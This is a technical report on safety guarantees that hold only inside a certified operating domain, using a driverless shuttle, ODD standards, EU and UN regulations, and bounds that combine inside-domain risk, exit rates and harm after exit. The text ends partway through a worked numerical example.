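# Safety guarantees that hold only inside a certified operating domain

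## What does a safety guarantee limited to an operating domain say?

A safety guarantee for a machine is an upper bound on the probability that the machine causes harm, together with the proof or test evidence behind it. Most such guarantees hold only within a stated range of conditions. Outside that range the machine may still be safe, but nobody has shown that it is. In the motor industry the range is called the *operational design domain* (ODD). *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (Shakeri, 2024) defines it as the part of a vehicle's possible surroundings in which its makers designed it to operate safely. Robotics, control theory and some proposals for proving things about AI systems have their own versions. The general term is *certified domain*, written $D$, which means the set of states or conditions in which someone has validated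 both the system's model and its safety bound.

If the system can leave $D$, its overall safety also depends on how often it leaves and what happens next. This mattered less when a person was in charge, because safety engineering often relied on a human operator to keep the machine within its limits, as a pilot does by avoiding extreme weather (Koopman and Widen, 2024, *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*). A driverless vehicle must itself refuse to set off in the wrong conditions and respond acceptably when an unforeseen event forces it out of its domain at short notice. Koopman and Widen conclude that a definition of safety restricted to a given environment is inadequate for such vehicles, and they would drop the restriction. That is a reasonable view of what should count as "safe". The conditional bound is still useful for calculating overall safety, but the calculation needs at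 least one other quantity, such as how often the system leaves $D$.

### A shuttle and its domain

The operator of a driverless passenger shuttle in a town might certify it for a fixed set of streets, certain kinds of weather and speeds up to a certain limit.

The *state* of the shuttle at a given moment is everything about the vehicle and its surroundings that affects what happens next, including its position and speed, the grip of the road surface, and the people and cars nearby. Time is divided into steps, which may last fractions of a second or whole hours, and the shuttle's *trajectory* is its sequence of states. The *horizon*, $T$, is the number of steps that a guarantee covers. It might span one trip or the vehicle's whole working life, and a bound that seems adequate for one trip can be worthless over a working life.

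The certified domain $D$ is then a region in the space of states. The shuttle is inside $D$ when it is on a certified street, in certified weather, and at or below the certified speed, and it is outside as soon as any of these conditions fails. It can leave $D$ by taking a wrong turn, or while waiting at a stop if heavy snow begins to fall. An *exit* is the first moment at which the system is outside $D$, whether or not anyone notices.

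The conditional probability of a collision *given* dry weather is the share of dry-weather cases in which a collision happens. It can be tiny even in a town where collisions are common, if the town is mostly wet. A guarantee that holds only inside a certified domain $D$ has the same form, with "inside $D$" in place of "dry weather".

### The two parts of the guarantee

As long as the shuttle is inside its certified domain, the chance of harm in any one step is at most $p$ (the *inside bound*), and the chance of leaving the domain in any one step is at most $q$ (the *exit bound*).

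To put this in symbols, let $h_t$ stand for any history of the first $t$ steps in which the shuttle has stayed inside $D$ and harmed nobody. Then, for every such history and every step before the horizon,

$$\Pr(\text{harm in the next step, before any exit} \mid h_t) \le p$$

$$\Pr(\text{exit in the next step} \mid h_t) \le q$$

The words "every such history" carry a good deal of weight. A figure for the average risk across all certified streets would not do, since the shuttle may spend most of its day at the worst junction among them. The phrase "before any exit" settles the bookkeeping. If the shuttle slides off a certified street and then hits a wall, the event belongs to the second line. A third number covers the collision with the wall. This is the *harm after exit*, $r$, an upper bound on the probability that harm follows an exit before the horizon ends:

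$$\Pr(\text{harm after the exit, by step } T \mid \text{exit}) \le r$$

Someone who knows nothing about the shuttle's behaviour outside $D$ has to set $r$ to 1.

Now suppose that the operator has only the first line, but has proved it in its strongest form, $p = 0$, which means that the shuttle never harms anyone while it is inside $D$. One copy of the shuttle runs on a closed loop that it cannot leave, so its total probability of harm is zero. A second copy, with the same software and the same proof, runs on a route whose first junction always puts it on an uncertified road, where a crash is certain, so its total probability of harm is one. The proof is correct for both copies, so it places no limit on the total probability of harm.

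With $q$ added, the chance of harm over the whole horizon is at most $T(p + qr)$. If $r$ is set to 1, the exit bound counts as much as the inside bound. An engineer can usually lower $p$ by narrowing $D$, for example to exclude rain, but the shuttle then leaves its domain more often because it still encounters rain, which raises $q$.

### Why learned models create the need

Calculating $p$ or $q$ requires a model of how the system behaves. In older control engineering, the model usually came from physics, and its users had a fair idea of where it stopped working. In many newer systems, the model is a neural network fitted to data, and its users can check its errors only where data was recorded.

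Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, made this precise for robots. It is often impossible, they note, to collect data everywhere in a robot's state space, especially when the space has many dimensions, so a learned model is accurate only near its training points. They therefore construct a "trusted domain", also called $D$, as a union of small balls around such points, and bound the model's error throughout it by

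$$\epsilon = L\,b + e$$

Here $e$ is the largest error at the training points in the domain, $b$ is the greatest distance from any point in the domain to the nearest training point, and $L$ is a Lipschitz constant, meaning a limit on how much the error can grow per unit of distance. In their one-dimensional illustration, the domain is the interval from −1 to 2, $e$ is 0.1161, $b$ is 0.3633 and $L$ is 0.1919, so the learned model's error is at most about 0.186 inside the interval. The bound fails outside the interval because the distance to the nearest training point grows and $L$ may be larger there, which can't be detected without samples.

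Their planner therefore keeps the robot inside the trusted domain. In tests on a simulated quadrotor and a robot arm, a baseline planned with the same learned model but ignored the error bound and the conditions for a stabilising controller. Under the baseline, the robot could drift from its plan and become unsafe. Because the baseline ignored both restrictions at once, the tests do not isolate the effect of the domain. They do show that a learned model good enough for safe planning under restrictions can be dangerous without them.

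Two features of this result limit its use for a shuttle. Knuth and colleagues assume that the true dynamics are deterministic, but those of a street with pedestrians are not. Their probabilities also measure something different from $p$. They estimate $L$ from samples, so that the estimate is high enough with some chosen probability $\rho$. The method needs three such constants, so the whole guarantee holds with probability at least $\rho^3$. This probability measures confidence that the certificate is correct, whereas $p$ is the rate at which harm occurs if the certificate is correct.

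A safety guarantee still needs such a domain even when the model predicts well on average. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, finds that predictive accuracy alone cannot establish safety, because errors can enter at any stage from sensing to feedback and persist through later updates. *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) observes that current learned models often don't include operational assumptions and uncertainty bounds, although a vehicle validated under particular conditions has to keep checking that those conditions still hold. When the model lacks this information, the boundary of $D$ has to come from another source, typically the people who wrote the ODD.

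The written operational design domain (ODD) may not match what the model learned. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) illustrates the mismatch with a traffic-sign detector built for Europe. A Chinese sign is outside the ODD. A rare European sign is inside it, but the detector may never have learned that sign from the handful of training images that show it. A third kind of sign is also inside the ODD and has enough training images, but the detector misses it because of how its developers tuned the training. If $D$ means the region that someone has validated, the last two kinds of sign are not in it, and an operator who takes $D$ from the ODD document will trust the inside bound where it has no support.

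### World model, safety specification, verifier

In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues gave a general account of what a proof of safety needs. They described a family of approaches, which they call guaranteed safe AI, that share three components. The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The *safety specification* states mathematically which outcomes are acceptable. The *verifier* proves that the specification holds in the world model, or bounds the probability that it does. For the shuttle, the world model would describe braking distances and the movements of pedestrians, the specification might forbid contact with any person, and the verifier would produce a proof or a probability bound that an outsider could check.

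The verifier's result is always relative to the world model. The forum post *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* explains that one can formally verify that a car will not crash in some situation if Newtonian physics is correct, but nobody is going to verify the physics itself. The post relies on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal driving rules under which a car should cause no accidents as long as its sensors are right and other drivers obey the law. Later edits added further conditions, including that no pedestrian jumps out away from a crossing and that no meteor or lightning strikes. Each added condition shrinks the domain of the proof. A shuttle operator can ignore meteors but would want to know how often pedestrians step into the road.

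Dalrymple and colleagues raise the problem of the domain in two places, one of which is their discussion of world models built on physics. Physical theories are extremely accurate over known ranges and unreliable outside them, so a proof that uses such a theory also depends on a requirement that nothing move the system beyond the domains where the theory is accurate. This report calls that kind of requirement a condition on exit.

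A model that is accurate only inside $D$ can still support a bound on the chance that the system leaves $D$. This is not quite circular, because the whole trajectory lies inside $D$ until the first exit. The model cannot support any claim about what happens after that exit, and it cannot account for causes of exit that it leaves out. If a world model of the shuttle omits weather, its exit bound will not account for snow, and the verifier will have no grounds to reject it.

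The other place is their example of an autonomous vehicle, which is designed to handle exits from its operating domain. Run-time monitors check whether the vehicle is still in the domain, and a backup system with a smaller core specification takes over when it is not. For the shuttle, the full specification might include obeying traffic law and keeping clear of emergency vehicles, while the core might only require stopping without hitting anyone. A smaller specification is easier to satisfy when many of the usual assumptions have failed, and proving that the backup system satisfies it is one way to get $r$ below 1. The proof still needs a model of the conditions in which the backup operates, so the guarantee still depends on a domain of some kind, presumably a larger one.

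Closely related ideas have received public funding. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* is a revised version of the thesis for a programme at ARIA, a British research funding agency. It recounts that the original thesis, from early 2024, proposed to show that frontier AI could do economically useful work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. The programme's thinking has since changed, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page now describes a £59 million effort to have fleets of AI agents model and verify critical software and cyber-physical systems, the class of computer-controlled machinery that includes driverless shuttles. Easier modelling and verification would help with both $p$ and $q$, but someone would still have to find out where the models hold.

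### Outside the domain, in danger, harmed

People often confuse three conditions when they talk about a vehicle "leaving its safe zone". Being outside $D$ means that nobody has established the bound for this state. Being in danger means being exposed to a hazard. The international machinery standard ISO 12100, the starting point for *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026), distinguishes a hazard, such as a hot surface, from a hazardous situation, in which a person comes within its reach. Being harmed means that the injury or damage has happened. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a pedestrian to show how these conditions are connected. A vehicle that fails to slow down properly is a danger only if someone is near it, and even then harm occurs only if nobody manages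 to control the encounter.

A system can be outside its domain without putting anyone in danger. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) gives the example of a hospital robot that could physically manage a crowded corridor, but hospital policy bars it from the corridor at certain hours. If the robot enters during those hours, every guarantee that depends on the domain lapses, even if it drives smoothly. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) describes a more worrying hypothetical, in which a vehicle has left its ODD without detecting the exit and still drives normally, but could no longer carry out the manoeuvre that would bring it to a safe stop. A single fault would then leave it with no assured way to reach safety. Near a boundary, the vehicle might cross back and forth many times without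 detecting it.

Robotaxis have supplied the intermediate cases. Koopman and Widen list one that drove through a construction zone and got stuck in wet concrete, and another incident in which downed power lines were dragged along the street. Many of the incidents on their list injured nobody. Danger can also arise without the vehicle leaving its ODD in any ordinary sense. Buses on city streets are well within a robotaxi's ODD, yet one robotaxi following an articulated bus tracked its front half, disregarded the back half and drove into it.

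Knuth and colleagues also define unsafe states, such as collisions with obstacles, separately from the trusted domain. A state can be both unsafe and inside the trusted domain, as in a collision with a well-mapped wall, so their planner has to avoid unsafe states while staying inside the domain.

What counts as harm depends on the specification. Under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, only injury to people counts. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles, uses the broader term loss, which includes damage to property and the environment. If a robotaxi drives into wet concrete and nobody is hurt, there is no harm under ISO 26262 but quite possibly a loss under UL 4600, so $r$ depends on which standard is used. An operator who estimates the shuttle's exit rate by counting crashes will miss every exit that didn't end in one, and so will underestimate $q$.

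## How do self-driving cars define their operating domain and stay inside it?

An operator can count a vehicle's exits from its operating domain only if someone has written down the domain's boundary. For road vehicles, this domain is called the operational design domain (ODD). SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), better known as J3016, gives the usual definition, which is the operating conditions under which a driving automation system "is specifically designed to function". SAE, a standards body for vehicle engineering, first issued the document in 2014. The conditions include restrictions on weather, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain kinds of traffic or road. The international standard ISO 34501 and European law use almost the same words.

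Shakeri objects that J3016 never defines "operating condition" or "restriction", so engineering teams can read the same ODD differently. J3016 also defines an ODD by what the makers intended, so an ODD can be wider than the certified domain $D$, as it was for the European traffic-sign detector.

### What an ODD lists

Engineers who write an operational design domain (ODD) usually start from a standard list of attributes. The British Standards Institution published one in 2020 as PAS 1883. The 2023 international standard ISO 34503 uses the same taxonomy and adds a high-level format for the definition, according to *OpenODD*, a concept paper from the standards association ASAM, which is developing a machine-readable language for ODDs. The 2025 edition of PAS 1883 is a guide to implementing the ISO standard.

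ISO 34503 sorts the attributes of an operational design domain (ODD) into scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements. Scenery covers regions, road types, lanes, surfaces and junctions. Environmental conditions include rain, wind, fog and the vehicle's data connection. Dynamic elements are other road users and the vehicle's designated speed. The shuttle's ODD would draw on all three groups, since its conditions concern streets, weather and speed.

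*Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) turns this taxonomy into templates that software can check. With one template, the software rejects any lane width outside the range of 2.7 to 3.2 metres. The direction of travel has no default, so anyone writing an ODD has to choose between left-hand and right-hand traffic. Templates like these catch a missing attribute only if the taxonomy contains it.

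Whether an ODD includes a condition it does not mention depends on the convention used. A *restrictive* definition includes only the conditions it lists, while a *permissive* one includes everything it does not exclude. Suppose the shuttle's ODD does not mention smoke. Under a permissive reading, a smoke-filled street is inside the ODD even if nobody has tested the shuttle in smoke, so the inside bound may be wrong there. Under a restrictive reading, the smoke causes an exit and counts towards $q$. The restrictive reading is safer for an operator who wants to treat the ODD as $D$, but the shuttle would have to recognise smoke to detect the exit.

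PAS 1883 acknowledges that no list of attributes can be exhaustive. ASAM therefore asks for a weaker form of completeness, in which whoever defines the operating domain classifies every attribute in the chosen taxonomy as clearly inside or outside it. This prevents gaps relative to the taxonomy but doesn't address conditions that the taxonomy's writers didn't anticipate.

### The operational domain and the ODD

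Shakeri also argues that PAS 1883 and ISO 34503 are misnamed. They classify everything that a vehicle might meet, which he calls the *operational domain* (OD), whereas an ODD belongs to a particular system and changes whenever its makers change the sensors or the design. He gives both terms a mathematical form. If $V_i$ is the set of values that attribute number $i$ can take, then

$$\mathrm{OD} = V_1 \times V_2 \times \cdots \times V_n$$

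Each element of the OD is one combination of values, such as a motorway with no pedestrian and a speed of 50 km/h. The ODD is the subset of combinations that satisfy a list of statements. Shakeri's example has three of them:

$$
\begin{aligned}
S_1 &: \text{road type} = \text{motorway}\\
S_2 &: \text{pedestrian present} = \text{false}\\
S_3 &: \text{speed} < 60\ \text{km/h}
\end{aligned}
$$

$$\mathrm{ODD} = \{x \in \mathrm{OD} : S_1(x) \wedge S_2(x) \wedge S_3(x)\}$$

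The road types are motorway, regional and rural, and pedestrians are either present or absent, which gives six combinations. The operational design domain (ODD) contains one of them, at speeds below 60 km/h.

Shakeri first gives the same ODD in English, which differs slightly from the formal version. The English version allows speeds up to 60 km/h, but the formal version excludes 60 itself. More importantly, the English version restricts the system to motorways "where pedestrians are prohibited", while the formal version requires that no pedestrian be present. If someone walks onto the motorway illegally, the vehicle is still inside the ODD under the English version but has left it under the formal one. A collision with that person would therefore count against the inside bound under the English version, but as harm after exit under the formal one. An operator could make $p$ look better by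 choosing the formal wording, without making anyone safer.

Writing the ODD as a set also defines how to check it during operation, with software evaluating the statements for the current combination of values and reporting whether all of them hold. The software can use only the values that the sensors measure, and Shakeri leaves measurement error to future work, along with the question of how long a statement may be false before it matters.

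### Ways to stay inside

A vehicle can control its speed and keep to permitted roads, but it can't control whether a pedestrian appears or snow begins to fall, so no single measure can prevent every kind of exit from its operational design domain (ODD). *Towards an Operational Design Domain That Supports the Safety Argumentation*, by Magnus Gyllenhammar and colleagues (2020), proposes four generic strategies for keeping the vehicle inside. A *safety case* is the structured argument and evidence that a system is safe enough for a given use. An ODD limits what the safety case has to cover, but the paper argues that the case is incomplete until it also ensures that the vehicle will not leave the ODD. Each strategy is assigned to a whole use case, meaning a collection of operating conditions, so engineers don't have to invent one for each condition.

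European rules for driverless vehicles contain several practical measures for keeping a vehicle inside its operating domain. One is to fix the area or route in advance. If a shuttle's software can plan trips only along certified streets, the shuttle will leave them only if it fails to follow the plan or someone diverts it. Another is to check the conditions before the automated system starts. This keeps the shuttle in its depot if heavy snow is falling in the morning, but it can't prevent the shuttle from being caught in snow that begins at noon.

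The vehicle has to anticipate changes during a trip. If snow is forecast to start in twenty minutes, the vehicle may have enough time to finish the route, but if it is forecast to start in two, there is only time to pull over. The European definition of a control strategy also includes temporary restrictions, such as a lower maximum speed when the vehicle reaches the boundary of its operational design domain (ODD). Slowing down for snow helps the vehicle stay inside its ODD only if the ODD permits snow at the lower speed, for example light snow at 15 km/h but not at 30.

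A self-driving car's last resort is to stop. *Minimal risk condition for safety assurance of automated driving systems* (Gyllenhammar, Brännström and colleagues, 2021) treats the minimal risk condition, a stable and usually stopped state, as a means of remaining in the ODD. This works for the shuttle if someone has validated standing still in heavy snow, so that a parked shuttle is still inside $D$ when the snow arrives. If the shuttle starts to stop only after the snow has become heavy, it has already left $D$, and stopping can reduce the harm after exit, $r$, but not $q$.

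### A safety argument with a goal for each bound

The operational design domain (ODD) is central to *A Safety Argument Fragment Towards Safe Deployment of Performant Automated Driving Systems* (Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and Törngren, 2025). The paper uses Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram in which a claim, or *goal*, is supported by smaller goals and eventually by evidence. The top goal is that the automated driving system is acceptably safe to operate, and a *quantitative risk norm* defines "acceptably".

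The norm is a list of loss events with a maximum acceptable frequency for each. A loss event is an accident or near-accident, so a norm might permit scraped paint far more often than a serious injury. If $f_j$ is the acceptable frequency of event type $j$ and $\lambda_j$ is its actual frequency, the system must satisfy

$$\lambda_j \le f_j \quad \text{for every } j$$

The list has to be exhaustive, because a type of accident missing from it would have no limit. Safety engineers have found it difficult to list every hazard. Listing every category of loss is easier, because the categories don't depend on how a particular system works and one generic category can hold the losses that fit nowhere else. The norm applies mainly to a fleet as a whole, although Gyllenhammar and colleagues allow extra limits in specific situations.

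To meet the norm, the vehicle estimates the probability of each loss event using a model of its situation and models of how often adverse events occur and how other road users behave. It then restricts its driving so that the frequencies of these events stay within the norm. For example, an animal running into the road is rare but can have severe consequences, so the vehicle may have to slow down where animals are common, before it detects one.

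This procedure depends on two further goals, that the models are valid within the ODD and that the vehicle stays within its ODD during operation. In this report's terms, the first supports $p$ and the second concerns $q$. Injuries inside the ODD and injuries after exits count toward the same limit, as some invented figures for the shuttle show. Suppose the norm permits one serious injury in 10 million hours, and valid models predict one in 20 million hours while the shuttle is inside. Exits may then cause at most one more in 20 million hours. If one exit in a thousand leads to a serious injury, the shuttle may leave its ODD no more than once in 20,000 hours, or once in four and a half years at twelve hours a day. A shuttle caught on the road by heavy snow every winter would exceed that limit, unless stopping safely made injuries after exit much rarer than one in a thousand.

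Gyllenhammar and colleagues break the validity goal into three parts. The models must correspond to the current ODD, engineers must re-evaluate them whenever the ODD changes, and the company must continuously collect operational data to confirm or reject them. This feedback loop runs across the fleet over the development cycle, so it does not alert an individual vehicle that a model has just become invalid.

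The whole argument has twenty goals, and the paper's table of research gaps lists eleven of them. Several concern how reliably the sensors and perception software estimate their own uncertainty. Others concern detecting anomalies, estimating the probability of every type of loss, and turning those estimates into limits on driving. The table also includes continuous data collection because its consequences for safety are not yet clear.

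The list does not include the goal of remaining within the ODD, which has no sub-goals. For this goal, Gyllenhammar and colleagues rely on the strategies from 2020. Triggering conditions detect an exit, and the response either hands control to a human driver or brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition. They accept that the triggers will sometimes fail to predict an exit and that some risk will always remain. They expect the risk to fall as evidence accumulates, but they give no figure for it and no method of calculating one.

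That looks like a research gap as serious as the eleven they list. The wording of the goal adds to the problem, because it claims without qualification that the vehicle remains inside the domain, so a single exit would refute it. The goals about the norm are statistical, and the norm needs a statistical claim here too, such as that the vehicle leaves less than once in 20,000 hours, which could still be true after an exit.

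### A separate claim for exits

In *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026), by contrast, assume that a vehicle will inevitably leave its operational design domain (ODD) at times if it operates in an *open context*, an environment too complex, unpredictable or changeable for anyone to specify fully in advance. They still treat preventing exits as a core aim of development. But because prevention will sometimes fail, they add a separate claim that the vehicle does not cause unreasonable risk when leaving its ODD.

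Their example is an automated truck that drives between logistics hubs. Its ODD includes motorways and slip roads and excludes heavy snowfall. The claim about leaving the ODD rests on three others: the truck must correctly determine the values of the ODD attributes (here, road type and snowfall), detect from those values that it has left the ODD, and then carry out a manoeuvre towards a minimal risk condition. The general template for the example contains only the first two claims. They add the third when they adapt the template to the truck, and remark that its absence points to a flaw in the template. Without the third claim, a safety case could have shown that the truck detects heavy snow without showing that it stops.

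Loba and colleagues attach indicators to these claims so that the operator can check them in service. One is the rate at which the truck fails to detect snowfall, and another is the share of triggered manoeuvres that end in a minimal risk condition. If an indicator crosses its threshold, the company might recalibrate the threshold, narrow the ODD or change the sensors. Both indicators bear on $r$, since they describe what happens once heavy snow has arrived. They don't measure how often the truck is on the road when heavy snow arrives, so an operator would need a separate figure for $q$.

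The argument also covers only exits involving listed attributes. If the truck meets a condition that its ODD does not mention, such as smoke, it can classify the road type and snowfall correctly and conclude that it is still inside the domain. The incompleteness of the taxonomies matters most here, because unforeseen cases are among the reasons for calling exits inevitable.

The two arguments are compatible, since Gyllenhammar and colleagues also require a response when prevention fails, and Loba and colleagues also want prevention. The practical difference is that a separate claim makes the response harder to overlook. The safety case for a vehicle that cannot avoid weather, such as the shuttle, needs both the separate claim and a figure for how often the vehicle will have to rely on the response.

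### What regulators require at the boundary

The European law that fits the shuttle is the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). It governs the approval of fully automated vehicles that carry passengers or goods within a predefined area or along a predefined route, and of automated valet parking. One part of its performance requirements deals specifically with driving at ODD boundaries. The system must

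- recognise the conditions and boundaries of its ODD, and determine whether the conditions for activation are met;
- detect and respond when a condition no longer holds;
- anticipate exits;
- perform a minimal risk manoeuvre when it reaches the boundary, and warn the on-board or remote operator if there is one.

The manufacturer sets the boundaries. The system must recognise conditions including rain and snow, fog, light, time of day, road markings, road category and, where applicable, geographical area. The requirements on boundaries specify abilities the system must have, but they set no maximum frequency of exits and no minimum probability of detecting one, so a manufacturer cannot derive an acceptable $q$ from them.

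The regulation's definition of unreasonable risk is also closer to a limit on risk inside the domain than to a limit on total harm. Risk is unreasonable if it is higher than for a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations "within the operational design domain". The comparison therefore seems to leave out what happens after a vehicle exits the domain, which the rules on minimal risk manoeuvres have to cover.

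Its recording requirements have a similar gap, because they don't list an exit from the ODD as a separate item. The vehicle must record collisions, failures, the start of a minimal risk manoeuvre and several other occurrences, with reasons where appropriate. Investigators could therefore trace an exit that the shuttle detected and stopped for, but an exit it never detected might leave no entry.

In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added rules for valet parking, where vehicles may drive no faster than 30 km/h. Under one rule, a vehicle may only appear to leave its operational design domain (ODD), for example because of a temporary error in its estimated position. If the system then confirms that the vehicle is inside the ODD, the error does not justify a minimal risk condition and the trip may continue immediately. This avoids many needless stops in car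 parks, but it depends on the second position estimate being correct. The amendment does not extend the rule to shuttles on public streets.

The United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted rules for driverless systems on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). UN News (2026) expected them to enter into force in about a month, but the official notice for the UN regulation gives a later date. The United Nations (2026) circulated draft Regulation No. 185 on 30 July. The draft will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the contracting parties object within six months, so it cannot take effect under this procedure before the end of January 2027.

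The UN rules require automated vehicles to drive at least as well as a competent human driver. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass-fail tests. Much will therefore depend on how authorities interpret a safety case. Under proposed guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the ODD might not need to change when a vehicle moves to a new area that falls within it. But the safety case needs an amendment if traffic laws or road users' behaviour there differ from those for which the manufacturer has demonstrated compliance. A shuttle could therefore move to a second town with the same ODD and still lack support for its safety guarantee there.

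Manufacturers will also have to report when a system needs to reach a minimal risk condition (the UN documents call it a *mitigated* risk condition) but fails to. SAE's *ADS: Annex 3-Failure to achieve an MRC* (2026), a proposal to revise the reporting annex, points out that the regulation does not require a report when the vehicle stops in an unsafe place. Figures from these reports would therefore understate the harm that occurs after vehicles leave their operating domain, because a shuttle that stopped on a level crossing would count as a success.

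The United States takes part in this work under a separate agreement on global technical regulations. In January 2026 its road safety agency, NHTSA, asked for public comments on the draft in *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). If the UN forum establishes the regulation, each party to the agreement is expected to start a national process to adopt all or part of it, and a party that finds it cannot must explain why. The notice places no duty on manufacturers at the ODD boundary. Earlier federal guidance, quoted by the French transport directorate DGITM (2022), recommends that manufacturers "define and document" the ODD of each highly automated system they have tested for use on public roads.

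## How do the two bounds combine into one probability of harm?

The European rules set no maximum rate of exits, so an operator who wants one must derive it from the total probability of harm it will accept. The bound given earlier, $T(p + qr)$, relates this total to the inside bound, $p$, the exit bound, $q$, and the probability of harm after an exit, $r$. The bound rests on very few assumptions, and the operator can tighten it by adding more.

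### Splitting harm at the first exit

Let $\tau$ be the time of the first exit and $\eta$ the time of the first harm, and let either be infinite if its event never happens. In a skid off a certified street that ends in a crash, $\tau$ comes before $\eta$. If the shuttle hits a cyclist on a certified street and only then skids off it, $\eta$ comes first. Every run with harm by time $T$ is one case or the other, so

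$$\Pr(\eta \le T) = \Pr(\eta \le T,\ \eta < \tau) + \Pr(\tau \le \eta \le T)$$

The first term is harm before any exit. The second is harm at or after the exit, which includes a crash that itself carries the shuttle over the boundary, so $r$ has to cover such crashes too. For the second kind of harm to happen, the shuttle must leave $D$ by time $T$ and harm must follow, which it does with probability at most $r$. Therefore

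$$\Pr(\text{harm by } T) \le \Pr(\text{harm before exit, by } T) + r \cdot \Pr(\text{exit by } T)$$

This argument also applies outside vehicles. Chatterjee, Novotný and Žikelić (2016), in *Stochastic Invariants for Probabilistic Termination*, use a special case of it to prove that computer programs with random steps will probably finish. One of their programs has two variables, $x$ and $y$, which start at 30 and 20. Each round adds a random amount between −¼ and 1 to $x$, and one between −1 and ¼ to $y$. The program finishes when $y$ drops below zero, but it gets stuck forever if $x$ falls to zero or below. On average, $x$ rises by ⅜ per round and $y$ falls by ⅜, so the program will almost always finish before it gets stuck.

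Chatterjee and colleagues' proof that the program finishes holds only while $x$ is at least 1. The region where $x \ge 1$ corresponds to $D$, and the harm is that the program never finishes. That harm has probability zero if $x$ stays in the region, and the probability that $x$ ever drops below 1 is at most $10^{-5}$, so the program finishes with probability at least 0.99999. This bound counts every exit as a failure, which amounts to setting $r = 1$, although a program whose $x$ has dropped to 0.5 could still finish.

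Their theorem also covers several regions by adding together the bounds on the probability of leaving each one. The shuttle's operator can likewise add separate bounds for leaving the certified streets, weather and speeds. The sum is a valid exit bound even if snow makes wrong turns more likely.

### From the whole horizon to single steps

The two probabilities on the right of the inequality cover the whole horizon, whereas $p$ and $q$ are rates per step. To connect them, let $S_t$ be the probability that after $t$ steps the shuttle is still inside $D$ and has harmed nobody. Only a shuttle in that position can cause its first harm inside $D$ in the next step, and it does so with probability at most $p$. The step therefore adds at most $p\,S_t$ to the probability of harm before exit. In the same way, it adds at most $q\,S_t$ to the probability of an exit. Summing over all steps gives

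$$\Pr(\text{harm by } T) \le (p + qr)\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} S_t \le T(p + qr)$$

The last inequality holds because no $S_t$ can exceed 1.

The derivation multiplies the probability of a situation by the probability of what happens next *given* that situation, so the steps don't need to be independent. One snowy hour can make the next hour more likely to be snowy, and a wet road can raise the chances of both harm and exit.

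The calculation requires all three numbers to be the right conditional probabilities. $p$ and $q$ are conditional on the shuttle having so far stayed inside $D$ and harmed nobody. $r$ is conditional on the shuttle having just left $D$ in one of the ways it actually leaves. Suppose that an emergency stop goes wrong once in 1,000 attempts on a dry road and once in 100 in heavy snow. If the shuttle leaves its domain because of heavy snow, $r$ has to reflect the second figure. An engineer who multiplies $q$ by the dry-road figure has implicitly assumed that snow causes exits but has no effect on braking. Other safety calculations can make a similar assumption of independence. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, point out that two redundant components, each failing at most once in $n$ uses, fail together at most once in $n^2$ uses if their failures are independent.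 The failures of a camera and a laser scanner are not independent if both work poorly in fog.

Requiring $p$ and $q$ to hold for *every* history inside $D$ is demanding. When dark clouds gather, the probability that heavy snow forces an exit within the hour might be one half, so a $q$ of $10^{-4}$ can hold for every history only if the shuttle heads for its depot as soon as they appear. The sum is still valid if, at each step, the *average* exit probability over all histories still inside $D$ and unharmed is at most $q$. That average is easier to obtain, but it depends on the climate, the routes and the operator's habits, and may be wrong if any of these changes.

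### A tighter formula for constant rates

When exits are common, $T(p + qr)$ overstates the risk because it keeps adding risk for shuttles that have already left the domain. A tighter bound is possible if the rates are constant and operation ends at the first exit, after which the shuttle either causes harm, with probability $r$, or goes out of service harmlessly.

Each step then has three possible outcomes: harm with probability $p$, exit with probability $q$, and neither with probability $1 - p - q$. Statisticians call harm and exit *competing risks* in this situation, because whichever happens first ends the process. The shuttle gets through $t$ steps with neither event with probability $S_t = (1 - p - q)^t$. The sum of these terms is a geometric series, so

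$$\Pr(\text{harm by } T) = \frac{p + qr}{p + q}\left(1 - (1 - p - q)^T\right)$$

The factor in large brackets is the probability that harm or exit has ended the process by time $T$. The fraction is the share of those endings that involve harm, either directly or after an exit.

This formula is exact when $p$, $q$ and $r$ are the true values, but an operator usually has only upper bounds. Too high a value of $q$ can make the result too low, because an early exit takes the shuttle out of service before it can do harm inside $D$. Suppose a shuttle with $p = 10^{-8}$ per hour never leaves its domain and runs for 100 million hours. Its probability of harm is about 63%, but with the valid upper bounds $q = 10^{-4}$ and $r = 10^{-2}$, the formula gives 1.01%. The result is a valid upper bound as long as it does not exceed $r$. If it does, the operator should go back to $T(p + qr)$, which never falls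 when $q$ rises.

### The shuttle's numbers

Suppose that the operator has established the following figures for the shuttle:

- $p = 10^{-8}$ per hour
- $q = 10^{-4}$ per hour
- $r = 10^{-2}$
- $T = 10{,}000$ hours, or a little over two years at twelve hours a day

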